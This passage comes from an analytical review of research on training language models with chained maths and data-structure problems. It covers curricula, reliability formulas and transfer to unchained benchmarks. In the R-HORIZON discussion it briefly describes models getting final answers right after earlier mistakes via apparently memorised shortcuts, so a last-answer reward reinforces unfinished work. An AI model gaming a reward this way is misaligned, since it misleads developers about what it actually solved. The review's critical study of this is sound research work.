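*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) gives further evidence for starting with short chains. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. With a curriculum, it reached 98% accuracy on problems up to a depth of 256. It also solved deeper problems with the curriculum than with the same amount of training on all difficulties at once.

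A curriculum doesn't need equal numbers of long and short chains. In a separate four-stage experiment, Motwani and colleagues halved the number of four-link chains and added more single problems. Accuracy on four links was almost unchanged (16.1% against 16.6%), but the model had to process 24% more text in training. Needing fewer long examples hardly matters for maths chains, which a program can generate with almost no effort, but it would matter a lot for long tasks that take experts weeks to write.

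### Do altered numbers explain part of the gap?

The scores of 83% on single problems and 35% on pairs don't come from quite the same problems, because chaining changes a number in every problem after the first. This could lower the score on pairs if the model partly remembers solutions to the original problems from its earlier training, or if the new numbers make the arithmetic harder and the story stranger.

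Hosseini and colleagues tested this directly. They also linked pairs of GSM8K problems by replacing a number in the second problem, but they gave models the altered problems on their own too. Most models did about as well on these as on the originals. On the linked pairs, some models got the first problem wrong because a second one followed it, for instance by overlooking the word "each". Others solved the first problem and then made careless mistakes on the second.

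This suggests that altered numbers are not the main cause, but they could still be for the chains that Motwani and colleagues built. Hosseini and colleagues kept the new answers close to the old ones, checked the altered problems by hand, and edited about a quarter so that they made sense. Motwani and colleagues describe only automatic filters, so their altered problems may well be stranger.

A second experiment by Motwani and colleagues found a much smaller shortfall on pairs of problems. They built chains from MATH, a collection of competition problems, using a different kind of adapter. It rewrites a number in terms of the previous answer but keeps its value, so a 4 might become "the previous answer minus 805". The larger Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct solved 74.0% of single problems and 52.6% of pairs, close to the 54.8% predicted if success on each problem were independent. The shortfall was larger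 on chains of three (29.4% against a predicted 40.5%) but small again on chains of four (26.0% against 30.0%). Keeping the numbers unchanged may explain the smaller shortfall on pairs, but the model and the problems were also different, and either could be the reason.

Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, which was given the altered GSM8K chains, is an extreme case. It solved 78% of single problems but only 12% of pairs. Training on pairs raised accuracy on pairs from 13% to 35%, and the next stage, on three-link chains, added almost nothing. The model's accuracy collapsed as soon as two problems were chained, and training reversed much of that drop within 200 steps, which looks more like trouble with an unfamiliar format than an inability to reason at length.

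Errors in grading or formatting may account for some of the gap. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) examines problems where models could solve the steps separately but not the whole. Depending on the model, 22 to 29% of these cases were such errors, such as a correct answer that the grader couldn't read. After the researchers removed them, 24 to 37% of the problem families still showed a real gap.

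Training on chains helps less when the original gap is smaller. On MATH, where the gap was smaller, the curriculum raised accuracy on chains of four problems from 26.0% to 31.4%, while training on single problems raised it to 29.0%. Some of the large gains on GSM8K chains probably come from fixing a weakness specific to small models and altered problems.

### A model of reliability

Motwani and colleagues describe a chain with a simple formula. Let *s*ⱼ be the probability that everything is still correct after link *j*. Then

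*s*ⱼ = *p* × *σ*ⱼ × *s*ⱼ₋₁

where *p* is the step accuracy and *σ*ⱼ is the horizon-dependent reliability at link *j*. For the first link *σ* is 1. If it were 1 for every link, the formula would reduce to *p*ⁿ. For the trained model, *p* is 0.86, and its results imply that *σ* is about 0.79 at the second link and 0.61 at the fifth.

*σ* covers everything apart from step accuracy, including altered numbers, confusing prompts, faulty grading and any difficulty in keeping track of values. A low *σ* therefore doesn't show that the model lacks any particular skill.

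The formula leads to a theorem about why a curriculum helps. With an outcome reward, the useful information comes mainly from attempts that get every link right. An update's signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how clearly it points in the right direction, is roughly proportional to the number of attempts in the batch times the success rate. If each link goes right half the time, a ten-link chain succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts and a 20-link chain about once in a million. To keep this ratio constant, the batch has to grow exponentially with the number of links. Even with a large enough batch, the improvement from each update shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer.

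A curriculum avoids this by adding a link only after the model has mastered the previous one. To succeed on ten links 50% of the time, the model must get each link right about 93% of the time, since 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. If it meets that standard at every stage, it reaches the newest link with every earlier link correct at least half the time, however long the chain. As the model approaches the standard on the new link, its mistakes there become rare, and the batch must be large enough to contain some. The tolerated error rate per link shrinks in proportion to 1/*H*, so the batch needs to grow only linearly with *H*. Motwani and colleagues show that rewarding every correct step would give the same scaling, but this would require checking each step.

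*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that a model that can already do single steps can learn from outcome rewards to combine them up to a critical length. Beyond that length, the reward gives the model almost no indication of how to improve.

The theorem does not describe the actual training very well. To reach even 50% accuracy on five links, the model would need about 87% on every link before moving on. In the experiment, it moved on after 200 steps regardless of its accuracy, and it never got above about 70% on any link after the first. Motwani and colleagues wrote in the 2025 abstract that a curriculum "achieves" the exponential saving, but changed this to "could achieve" in the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

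The proof also assumes that training on shorter chains can't improve the reliability of a later link. Under this assumption, training on pairs can raise *p* and bring the model to the third link more often, but it can't change *σ*₃. If that were true of real models, chained training would have to teach each length separately, and there would be no general skill of working over many steps.

The results from the separate stages fit the assumption fairly well. Training on pairs raised accuracy on the second link from 0.47 to 0.65, but on the third only from 0.47 to 0.51. Training on three links then raised accuracy on the third to 0.67 and left the fourth at about 0.41.

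Averaged over chains of six, seven and eight links, accuracy rose more than tenfold, from about 0.3% to 3.0%, while accuracy on five links less than tripled. If the later links had kept their old reliability, accuracy should have risen by about the same factor on the longer chains as on five links. So the model seems to have become more reliable at links it had never practised. The evidence is thin, with only about 30 correct answers, and a 3% success rate is far from competence.

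### Did the model learn anything new?

Yue and colleagues found that an untrained model catches up with one trained by reinforcement learning when both get enough attempts. Motwani and colleagues therefore compared their models on chains of six, seven and eight problems, with up to 128 attempts per chain. As the number of attempts grew, the model trained on single problems soon did no better than the untrained one. The model trained on chains was still well ahead at 128 attempts, so Motwani and colleagues conclude that it had learned new abilities.

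A model that can solve each problem in a chain within 128 attempts may still be unlikely to complete the whole chain in that many. Suppose it solves each of five problems 10% of the time. With 128 attempts at any one of them, it will almost certainly succeed at least once. But it gets all five right in the same attempt only once in 100,000 tries, so its chance of completing the chain within 128 attempts is about one in 800. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) makes this point for pairs of problems. Even if linking the problems does no harm, success on the pair after several attempts is lower than the separate success rates would suggest, because the model may solve each problem in a different attempt.

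A modest gain in reliability can therefore look like a new ability. If every chain is equally hard and training raises the success rate per attempt from 0.1% to 3%, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts rises from 12% to 98%. In this example, the untrained model could already produce correct solutions, but only very rarely. The test does show that practice on chains improved the model in a way that practice on single problems did not. Whether that improvement is a new skill or better reliability is partly a matter of definition, but the result doesn't show that the untrained model was incapable of solving the chains.

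### Transfer to problems nobody chained

Motwani and colleagues then tested the model on problems it had not practised in any form. AIME is a difficult American maths competition for school students. GSM-Symbolic P2 contains harder variants of GSM8K problems. The next three tests are puzzles in logic, graphs and word order. Hash-hop requires the model to follow links between random strings of characters in a long text, and LongBench-v2 asks questions about long documents.

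| Test | Untrained | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.10% | 6.88% | 10.52% |
| AIME 2025 | 1.77% | 2.71% | 3.02% |
| MATH-500 | 64.20% | 66.20% | 69.20% |
| GSM-Symbolic P2 | 43.08% | 47.60% | 52.00% |
| Propositional logic | 22.90% | 12.40% | 47.10% |
| Largest island in a grid | 15.00% | 17.00% | 22.50% |
| Sentence reordering | 9.60% | 9.80% | 18.80% |
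| Hash-hop | 15.98% | 14.76% | 18.73% |
| LongBench-v2 | 35.00% | 35.30% | 37.90% |

The model trained on chains came first in every row, which is hard to explain by luck, but most of the gains are small. The original abstract highlights the doubling on AIME 2024, a 30-problem exam on which the average number solved rose from about 1.5 to about 3.2. On AIME 2025, the model barely beat the one given ordinary training. Accuracy also fell slightly on geometry puzzles, from 3.7% to 2.6%, and on the Game of Life, a simulation with simple rules, from 76.2% to 74.9%.

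The logic result stands out but is hard to interpret. Training on single maths problems nearly halved the score, and training on chains doubled it. Changes that large in a small model may reflect how it lays out its answers more than how well it reasons.

The AIME problems that the model newly solved are a better clue to what transferred. Motwani and colleagues drew each problem as a graph of calculations, in which height is the number of calculations that must be done in sequence and width is how much the solver has to keep track of at once. The problems that the untrained model could solve averaged 6.8 in height and 8 in width. The newly solved ones averaged 10.3 in height and 4.7 in width, which made them long and narrow, like the training chains. There were only a few of them, but they suggest that the model got better at following one long line of work and not at keeping track of several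 at once.

### Stronger models and longer chains

*R-HORIZON* (2025) extends the idea to models that write long chains of thought. It builds its chains in a similar way to the MATH chains. The researchers keep only problems that contain an integer and have an integer as their answer. Another model then looks for a number in each problem that is needed to solve it. A program replaces that number with a variable, defined as the previous problem's answer plus a constant.

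In one of the chains, the first problem is about a game with tokens, and its answer is 809. In the next, a woman's morning walk takes four hours, and the prompt gives that number as the previous answer minus 805. The final answer is the same as in the original problem, so altered numbers can't explain any drop in accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from AIME 2025 but got all five right in only 24.6% of five-problem chains. Independent errors would give about 51%. Qwen3-235B-Thinking fell from 92.3% to 29.2% on the same exam, where independent errors would give 67%. On AIME 2024 it fell only from 93.7% to 69.2%, close to the 72% expected from independent errors. The extra drop from chaining therefore depends heavily on the problems, even for the same model. This may be because the 2025 problems need more reasoning or because the older exam was more familiar from training.

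The researchers found several weaknesses behind the failures:

- Most errors were mistakes within a problem. Mistakes in working out the variable that connects two problems became more common on longer chains but were still fairly rare.
- When models rechecked their work, they mostly rechecked the current problem. In more than half of the cases they never looked back at an earlier one.
- Models spent too much of their reasoning on the early problems, and some stopped before reaching the last.

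They then trained R1-Qwen-7B, a small model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The table gives its accuracy on single problems, averaged over four sets of competition problems, and on two kinds of chain.

| Training | Single problems (average) | Two AIME 2024 problems | Eight MATH500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 66.4% | 16.4% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 74.3% | 16.7% | 8.4% |
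| Chains of two | 76.1% | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Chains of two, all answers required | 75.9% | 38.8% | 26.8% |
| Chains of four | 73.7% | 34.8% | 50.6% |
| Mix of one to four | 72.8% | 32.8% | 47.8% |

The last column is probably the best evidence in this section that chained training can work. After practice on single problems, the model solved 95.6% of single MATH500 problems but only 8.4% of eight-problem chains, where about 70% would be expected if success on each problem were independent. After practice on chains of four, it solved 50.6% of eight-problem chains, against an expected 64% or so. That closed most of the gap, on chains twice as long as any in its training. The model in Motwani and colleagues' experiment did not come close to this result. The model trained on chains was only slightly less accurate on single problems than the model trained on single problems.

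These results also cast doubt on whether a curriculum is essential. *R-HORIZON* trained directly on chains of four, and its mix of lengths worked nearly as well, although both approaches had failed on GSM8K chains. Both probably worked because *R-HORIZON* kept only chains with an expected success rate above 25%. The theorem is about the success rate, which can be kept high by using a curriculum, choosing easier problems or starting with a stronger model.

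The model trained on chains learned, among other things, to ration its effort across problems. In one four-problem chain, the model trained on single problems spent about 11,000 tokens on the morning walk problem without solving it. It then guessed that the answer was 100, used the guess in the third problem and never attempted the fourth. The model trained on chains solved all four problems in about 9,300 tokens. It also looked back at earlier problems more often.

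Rationing effort is useful in any long task, but it is a narrower skill than keeping track of a complicated project. The comparison with ordinary training is also slightly unfair, because practice on single problems never rewards saving effort for later.

Requiring every answer to be right worked better than rewarding only the last one. Models often got the last answer right after an earlier mistake, even though the last problem depends on all the others. The gap between last-answer accuracy and whole-chain accuracy widened as the chains got longer. The researchers suspect that the models remembered some of the problems from earlier training, a shortcut they can use when the problems keep their original numbers. A reward for the last answer alone then reinforces some chains that the model didn't really complete. Checking all the answers takes almost no extra work here because the program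 that builds the chain already has them.

The model's attempts lost variety faster when it trained on chains than when it trained on single problems. Motwani and colleagues warn that this may limit how much the model explores, which complicates their claim that chaining keeps training productive for longer.

### Chaining as a way to reuse easy problems

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) were more interested in making full use of a limited supply of problems than in long tasks. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 MATH problems, the share it solved on every attempt passed 50% within 50 steps and settled at around 75%, leaving only about 3,000 problems it could still learn from.

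So they linked the problems, mostly in pairs, much as *R-HORIZON* did. A language model wrote the connecting text and checked each step for mistakes, leaving about 199,000 of a possible 240,000 pairs. They compared training on these pairs with training on the original problems, using the same number of updates. "All tests" in the table is the average over six collections of unchained questions, four in maths and two covering many subjects. The last two columns show accuracy on chains of three, which neither model had practised.

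| Model | All tests: original | All tests: pairs | AIME 2024: original | AIME 2024: pairs | Chains of three: original | Chains of three: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 28.1% | 31.4% | 23.3% | 30.5% | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 31.2% | 34.9% | 26.1% | 36.9% | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 37.5% | 41.8% | 34.4% | 44.5% | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 29.2% | 39.7% | 25.2% | 46.4% | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Xu and colleagues say the benefit grows with the size of the model. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The gain for the 30B model is so large partly because ordinary training worked badly on it, leaving it with a lower score than the 14B model. From 4B to 14B, the gain on all tests grew only from 3.3 to 4.3 percentage points. The basic result is solid, though, because it held for all four sizes and for a small model from another family. The scores also hardly varied when Xu and colleagues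 repeated the 30B runs from three random starting points.

With 12,000 training prompts, the 4B model averaged 30.3% across all tests after training on linked pairs, compared with 28.1% after training on the original problems. It averaged 24.8% when the same two problems were simply placed one after the other, and 28.0% when the prompt supplied the answer to the first problem. So the model benefited from the pairs only when it had to work out the first answer and then use it.

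Errors at the connection between problems also became rarer. Xu and colleagues examined 40 cases in which the original model could solve both problems separately but not as a pair. In 22 of them, it went wrong at the connection. After training on pairs, the model still failed 13 of the 40, but only seven of those failures were at the connection. *R-HORIZON* reports that most errors were inside the problems, but the categories aren't the same, because Xu and colleagues count a model that gets stuck rechecking its work as a failure at the connection.

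Longer chains helped when they came after shorter ones. After training on the original problems and then on pairs, the 4B model scored 33.0% on AIME 2024, and a further stage on chains of three raised its score to 37.9%. The extra stages also meant extra training, so not all of the gain is due to the longer chains. When each model trained at only one length, the one trained on chains of three scored slightly lower than the one trained on pairs (29.8% against 30.3% on all tests). Beyond some point, adding links to the same problems doesn't seem to improve a model much by itself.

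Repeated attempts are more informative on these tests than on long chains, because the test problems are not chained. Given 32 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the 4B model trained on the original problems solved 17 at least once, and the one trained on pairs solved 20. This suggests that chained training can enable a model to solve some new problems, although a difference of three is small. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, success within eight attempts fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.8%.

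Xu and colleagues also report promising evidence that training on pairs of problems helps a model recover from mistakes. When the 4B model changed its final answer partway through an AIME problem, the new answer was right 9% of the time after ordinary training and 26% of the time after training on pairs. An outcome reward on a chain might encourage such corrections, because the model loses the whole reward if it doesn't catch a mistake in the first problem. But the two models were correcting different mistakes, and the better model's may have been easier to fix. A fairer test would put the same mistake in both models' work and compare how often they correct it.

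## Whether separately learned skills combine by themselves

In the *h1* experiments, practice on single maths problems barely improved a small model's accuracy on chains of them. The reason is hard to find using maths problems, because a language model has already read many worked solutions in which one result feeds into the next. Several research groups have therefore built artificial tasks in which they know every skill a model needs and every way the skills connect. If separately learned skills combine by themselves, developers can train on short tasks without chaining them; otherwise, they need to know what the training data must contain.

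### Three ways to connect operations

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Yu He, Yingxi Li and colleagues tested whether separately learned skills combine by themselves, using tasks on data structures, the ways programs organise information. An atomic task is a single operation, such as inserting a number into a list. A chained task is a series of operations, and the model has to give the final result. Chained tasks differ in which operations depend on which. In the examples below, positions in a list count from zero.

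| Structure | Small example |
|---|---|
| One skill repeated | Start with [5, 9]. Insert 7 at position 1, then insert 2 at position 0. Answer: [2, 5, 7, 9] |
| Skills alternating | Start with [1, 2, 3]. Insert 4 at position 2, delete the number at position 0, then insert 5 at position 1. Answer: [2, 5, 4, 3] |
| Branches that merge | Find the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in [−1, 4, 3, −2] by working on each half separately and then combining the results. Answer: 7 |

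When the model inserts and deletes, it needs only the latest version of the list. To merge two halves, it has to look back past its work on the right half to retrieve the result from the left. It also has to record the best sum on each side that touches the middle, because the largest sum overall may cross it. For example, if the largest sum in the left half is 4, the largest in the right half is 3, and both touch the middle, the largest overall is 4 + 3. The task in the experiment, building a segment tree, repeats this merging at every level. The model halves a list until only single numbers remain, then combines the results on the way back up.

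### Single operations against sequences

Yu He and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences of operations. Both copies received the same number of reinforcement-learning updates, with an outcome reward. Apart from segment trees, the tasks covered five data structures, including lists, search trees and hash maps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30. In a sequence of insertions and deletions, the length is both the number of operations and the starting size of the data structure, so the longer tests are harder in two ways.

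When the task was repeated insertion, training on single operations improved single operations but helped only a little on sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The difference was larger when insertions alternated with deletions. Training on single operations then gave little or no gain on sequences, but the copy trained on sequences did about as well on single operations as the copy trained only on those. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same asymmetry.

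The gap between performance on separate operations and on whole tasks was widest for segment trees. Every version of the model was nearly perfect at the separate operations, but the version trained only on those operations fell to almost zero accuracy on whole trees. The version trained on whole trees did much better, but its accuracy also dropped sharply as the lists got longer.

Both copies received the same number of updates, but the one trained on sequences got more practice, because a sequence of ten operations gives a model ten operations to learn from. The extra practice might explain part of the difference on insertions and deletions, but it can't explain the segment-tree result, because the model already got those operations right and more practice on them would hardly have helped.

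Yu He and colleagues conclude that merging branches is a bigger obstacle than either length or switching between skills. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because building a segment tree is also a much longer task. A list of 30 numbers produces a tree with 59 nodes, which takes 147 operations to build, and the answer must give six numbers for every node. A sequence of 30 insertions and deletions ends with a list of about 42 numbers. A model that got each operation right 99.5% of the time would complete 30 operations without error 86% of the time and 147 operations only 48% of the time, even if merging were no harder than any other operation.

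### Why accurate steps are not enough

The same study offers a theoretical explanation. Let *ε* be the model's error rate on single operations of the kind it practised. The chance that it fails a task of *T* steps is then at most

*C* × *ε*

where *C* measures how well the practice covered the situations that come up in the task. To calculate it, take any situation and add up its probability at each of the *T* steps, assuming no mistakes so far. Divide the total by the situation's probability in the practice data. *C* is the largest value this ratio takes for any situation.

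If the task has the same mix of situations as the practice, *C* equals *T*. An error rate of 1% over 30 steps then gives a failure rate of at most 30%, close to the 26% implied by the formula *p*ⁿ. But if some situation is ten times as common in the task as in the practice, *C* is at least 300, and the limit on the failure rate is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

When a model alternates between skills, it may have to work on a data structure that, after many insertions and deletions, looks unlike those in the practice data. Branches are a worse problem, because several operations can be ready at once and practice on single operations never includes choosing between them. Even perfect accuracy on single operations therefore doesn't limit how often the model fails.

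The guarantee in the other direction, from whole sequences to single steps, doesn't weaken with length. If a mistake on the first step always ruins the task, a model that completes 95% of sequences must get at least 95% of first steps right. The guarantee is very weak for a model that completes few sequences, so it doesn't explain why the copy trained on segment trees stayed nearly perfect at single operations while failing on large trees. Both results describe the worst case, and a real model may do much better.

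### Imitation, new skills and software tools

Yu He and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on alternating insertions and deletions. For the fine-tuning, a program wrote a perfect worked solution to each training problem, and the model learned to imitate these solutions. The fine-tuned model did well at the lengths it had practised but much worse on longer problems, where the model trained by reinforcement learning held up better. Ross and Bagnell's argument about flawless experts may partly explain this, because the program's solutions never contain a mistake or a correction.

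Training on sequences still helped, though less, when the inputs changed but the operations stayed the same, such as when search trees became more lopsided. It helped only modestly when a task required a new operation. For example, building a KD-tree, a kind of search tree for points in two dimensions, requires splitting the points along a chosen dimension. Training directly on building KD-trees worked far better.

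A pilot study tested software tools instead of data structures, using requests from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on 300 requests that needed one call, and another trained on 300 that needed several. The same asymmetry appeared, with training on single calls transferring poorly to requests that needed several.

The calls in each request run in parallel, though. A typical request asks for the weather in several cities, and no call needs the result of another. The pilot therefore doesn't test whether the model can carry a result from one step to the next, which was the hard part of the data-structure tasks. A model that has only practised requests with one call might simply have learned to stop after one.

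### Nested string functions

The sequences in the data-structure experiments had at least five operations. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, trained on just two at a time. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. If one function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another appends the string's mirror image, applying them in that order to "tiheass" gives "tiheas" and then "tiheassaehit".

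Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. The model produced example solutions while it could see the functions' definitions. They then fine-tuned it on those solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each function did. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on either single functions or nested pairs, using some of the functions and keeping the rest for testing. To succeed on the test, the model therefore had to combine functions it had never practised combining.

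Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and was close to zero on three or more functions. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model got 64% of pairs right, about 30% of problems with three functions and about 15% of those with four.

The model did generalise to chains longer than pairs, but not reliably. Accuracy roughly halved with each added function, whereas independent errors at 90% accuracy per function would have left it at 73% for three functions and 66% for four.

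Supervised training on pairs did much worse. The method used, rejection fine-tuning, has the model make its own attempts and then imitate the correct ones. The model reached only 15% on pairs and never passed 2.6% on three functions. Since it was imitating its own work, the problem of a flawless expert doesn't explain these low scores very well. A more likely reason is that rejection fine-tuning discards wrong attempts, while reinforcement learning also makes them less likely.

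The training also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. On problems with three functions, the original model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers and misinterpreted it in over a third. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, it never ignored the nesting. It got 28% of the problems right, and in another 55% it got the nesting right but made a mistake in one of the functions.

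Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning taught a new skill. But the first stage gave the model about 116,000 examples that each needed exactly one function, which may have taught it to stop after one. The second stage could have worked partly by undoing that habit. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), which tests models that learn from examples in the prompt, also points to difficulty in recognizing that a task combines several skills and matching each skill to the right step.

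The most surprising result concerns a different task, Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had separately learned the basic skills of Countdown and of the string task solved 17% of Countdown puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20%, and including pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. With four numbers, the model trained on pairs solved about 6%, while the other two solved almost none. A model that had practised pairs of string functions but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. So practice at combining skills helped on an unrelated task, but only when the model already had the skills that task required.

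### Whether the model must see combinations first

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (*Select and Improve*, 2026) got a result that seems to conflict with this. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic that uses 11 numbers with made-up names, first through supervised training and then through reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. The model improved substantially during reinforcement learning if the supervised examples had included chains of two problems, but not at all if they had included only separate problems, even though it could solve the individual problems.

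Ma and Anand (2026) report a similar result in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. Their models write short programs that transform coloured grids, using a library of 119 operations. After supervised training on programs with one operation, followed by reinforcement learning, the models solved none of the tasks that needed two.

These results probably conflict less than they appear to, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from, as with long maths chains. The model in the string experiment already solved some pairs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from separate problems to chains of at least three, and Ma and Anand's model almost never succeeded on two operations before it had seen examples. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

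Other work mostly supports the view that combination needs its own practice:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate maths skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but the models mostly failed on problems that needed two skills together.
- Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, trained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements. Reinforcement learning then let it solve problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Its earlier training had already included chains, so this fits the pattern.
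- *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) describes a partial exception. Two small Qwen models learned separately to reason from remembered facts and from facts in the prompt, and some ability to combine the two appeared without any combined examples.

A developer who includes combinations still has to make sure that they require combining. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally, for example, is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is a single operation in the library. When Ma and Anand gave an 8-billion-parameter model supervised training on pairs with such a one-step equivalent, it solved only 0.6% of new two-operation tasks within 64 attempts. With pairs that had no equivalent, it solved 18.3%. Even with these pairs, the grids shown to the model had to rule out simpler explanations, and success fell to 6.9% when the grids were chosen carelessly.

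Examples that allowed a shortcut also did harm. With the total held at 100 examples, success fell from 14.7% to 3.6% as their share rose from 16% to 77%. Chains made by joining tasks automatically may have the same problem, because a chain can look long and still allow a shortcut. The *R-HORIZON* models that got the last answer right after an earlier mistake had apparently found one.

Training on longer programs helped mainly on programs of the same length. Adding 250 examples with three operations raised success on three-operation tasks from 1.0% to 9.2%, but on four-operation tasks only from 1.4% to 3.0%. Another 250 examples brought these figures to 10.6% and 2.4%. Reinforcement learning didn't raise success on three or four operations.

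The string model got further, possibly because it only had to execute a plan. A nested expression states which functions to apply and in what order. In the grid tasks, the model is given examples of inputs and outputs and must work out which operations connect them. If this is the reason, training on short combinations extends a model's ability to follow a plan much further than its ability to make one.

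The problems used in reinforcement learning also have to be hard enough. In the same arithmetic experiments, Krishnamurthy and colleagues had the model find an unknown starting number by undoing a series of steps. After learning from examples with two to five steps, it solved 39% of problems with six to nine. Reinforcement learning on two to five steps lowered this to 26%, while reinforcement learning on six to nine steps raised it to 96%.

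### Shape and length in Countdown

Countdown lets researchers study a problem's length separately from its shape. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning to train three sizes of Qwen2.5 on puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested them on puzzles with five and six. The table gives the share of puzzles each model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

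| Model size | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 6 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 100% | 94% | 68% | 41% |
| 3B | 100% | 95% | 68% | 45% |
| 7B | 100% | 98% | 75% | 45% |

The models clearly solved longer puzzles than they had practised, although allowing them 32 attempts makes them look more dependable than they are. They also handled new patterns of the same length. Park and colleagues removed every puzzle with the pattern A ÷ B + C from training, along with all its four-number extensions, and the 1.5B model still learned to solve such puzzles. The untrained model could write expressions of this form but rarely did so for the right puzzle, so reinforcement learning seems to have taught it when to use them.

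Some four-number patterns were much harder than others. For patterns whose last calculation is a division, the next table shows how often the models' answers in each pattern were right.

| Shape | Example | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal parts | (A + B) ÷ (C − D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Complicated part first | (A × B − C) ÷ D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Complicated part last | A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

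Park and colleagues attribute the low scores in the bottom row to a "lookahead bottleneck". A model writes from left to right, so in A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) it has to commit to dividing A before writing the expression in parentheses that makes the division useful. The evidence for this is strong only for the smallest model, where the bottom two rows differ by 16 percentage points, compared with one point for the 3B model and three for the 7B model. When the last calculation is a subtraction, the 7B model does slightly better with the complicated part last.

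The advantage of equal parts is more consistent across sizes. Park and colleagues conclude that a problem's difficulty depends more on its structure than on its length. That is true if length means how many numbers a puzzle has. But in (A + B) ÷ (C − D), the addition and subtraction don't depend on each other, so only two calculations have to happen in sequence, as in a three-number puzzle. The other shapes need three. Length may therefore matter if it counts only the steps that need an earlier result.

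Equal parts are the easiest shape in Countdown, but merging branches was the hardest structure in the data-structure experiments. The difference probably comes from how much the model has to keep track of, not from branching itself. Each branch of a four-number puzzle produces one number, which appears a few characters away from where the model needs it. A large segment tree has dozens of branches, with several numbers for each.

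Park and colleagues tested whether shape matters outside puzzles by looking at Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the supervised training data, the harder part came second in 35% of proofs that split into two parts. After reinforcement learning, it came second in 29% of the model's own two-part proofs on the same problems. On new problems the figure was 13%, although the reference proofs were spread about evenly across the three shapes. The model evidently avoids proofs that leave the hard part until last, but this doesn't show that they are harder for it. Also, the model from before reinforcement learning wasn't available, so the comparison uses the training data in its place.

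### From invented worlds to real questions

*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that practice on artificial combinations transfers widely. A multi-hop question requires connecting several facts. The main training set, PhantomWiki, consists of encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, with questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" A program generates the articles, questions and answers, so the data costs almost nothing and contains no facts about the real world. Three other training sets contained arithmetic word problems, questions about family trees, and puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth.

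Kabra and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four models, with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 questions from each set. They then tested the models on five collections of multi-hop questions. Four are based mainly on real facts from Wikipedia or Wikidata, and the fifth rewrites such questions to remove facts a model might remember. The prompt contained all the necessary information, mixed with irrelevant paragraphs. Every training set led to improvements. After training on PhantomWiki, Qwen3-0.6B's F1 score rose by between 56% and 131% in relative terms, depending on the test. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for partly correct answers.

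Some of this could come from learning to present answers in the required format. To check, Kabra and colleagues trained the models with a reward for the format alone. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 0.02 to 0.43 on HotpotQA, one of the real collections, so much of its improvement came from learning the format rather than from reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, went only from 0.36 to 0.38, which makes it the clearest case of real transfer. Kabra and colleagues say that format training didn't help Qwen3-1.7B either, but its score on HotpotQA rose from 0.59 to 0.64. Training on the arithmetic problems brought it to 0.67, so format could account for more than half of that gain.

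Changes in the model's reasoning support this. MuSiQue, another of the collections, supplies the correct answers to its intermediate questions, and the model's reasoning included these answers more and more often as training went on. The reward had depended only on final answers to questions about invented people or quantities.

As in the other experiments, supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions, transferred less well than reinforcement learning. The table compares the two methods of training on the arithmetic problems.

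| Model | Test | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | New arithmetic problems (accuracy) | 2% | 77% | 65% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HotpotQA (F1) | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
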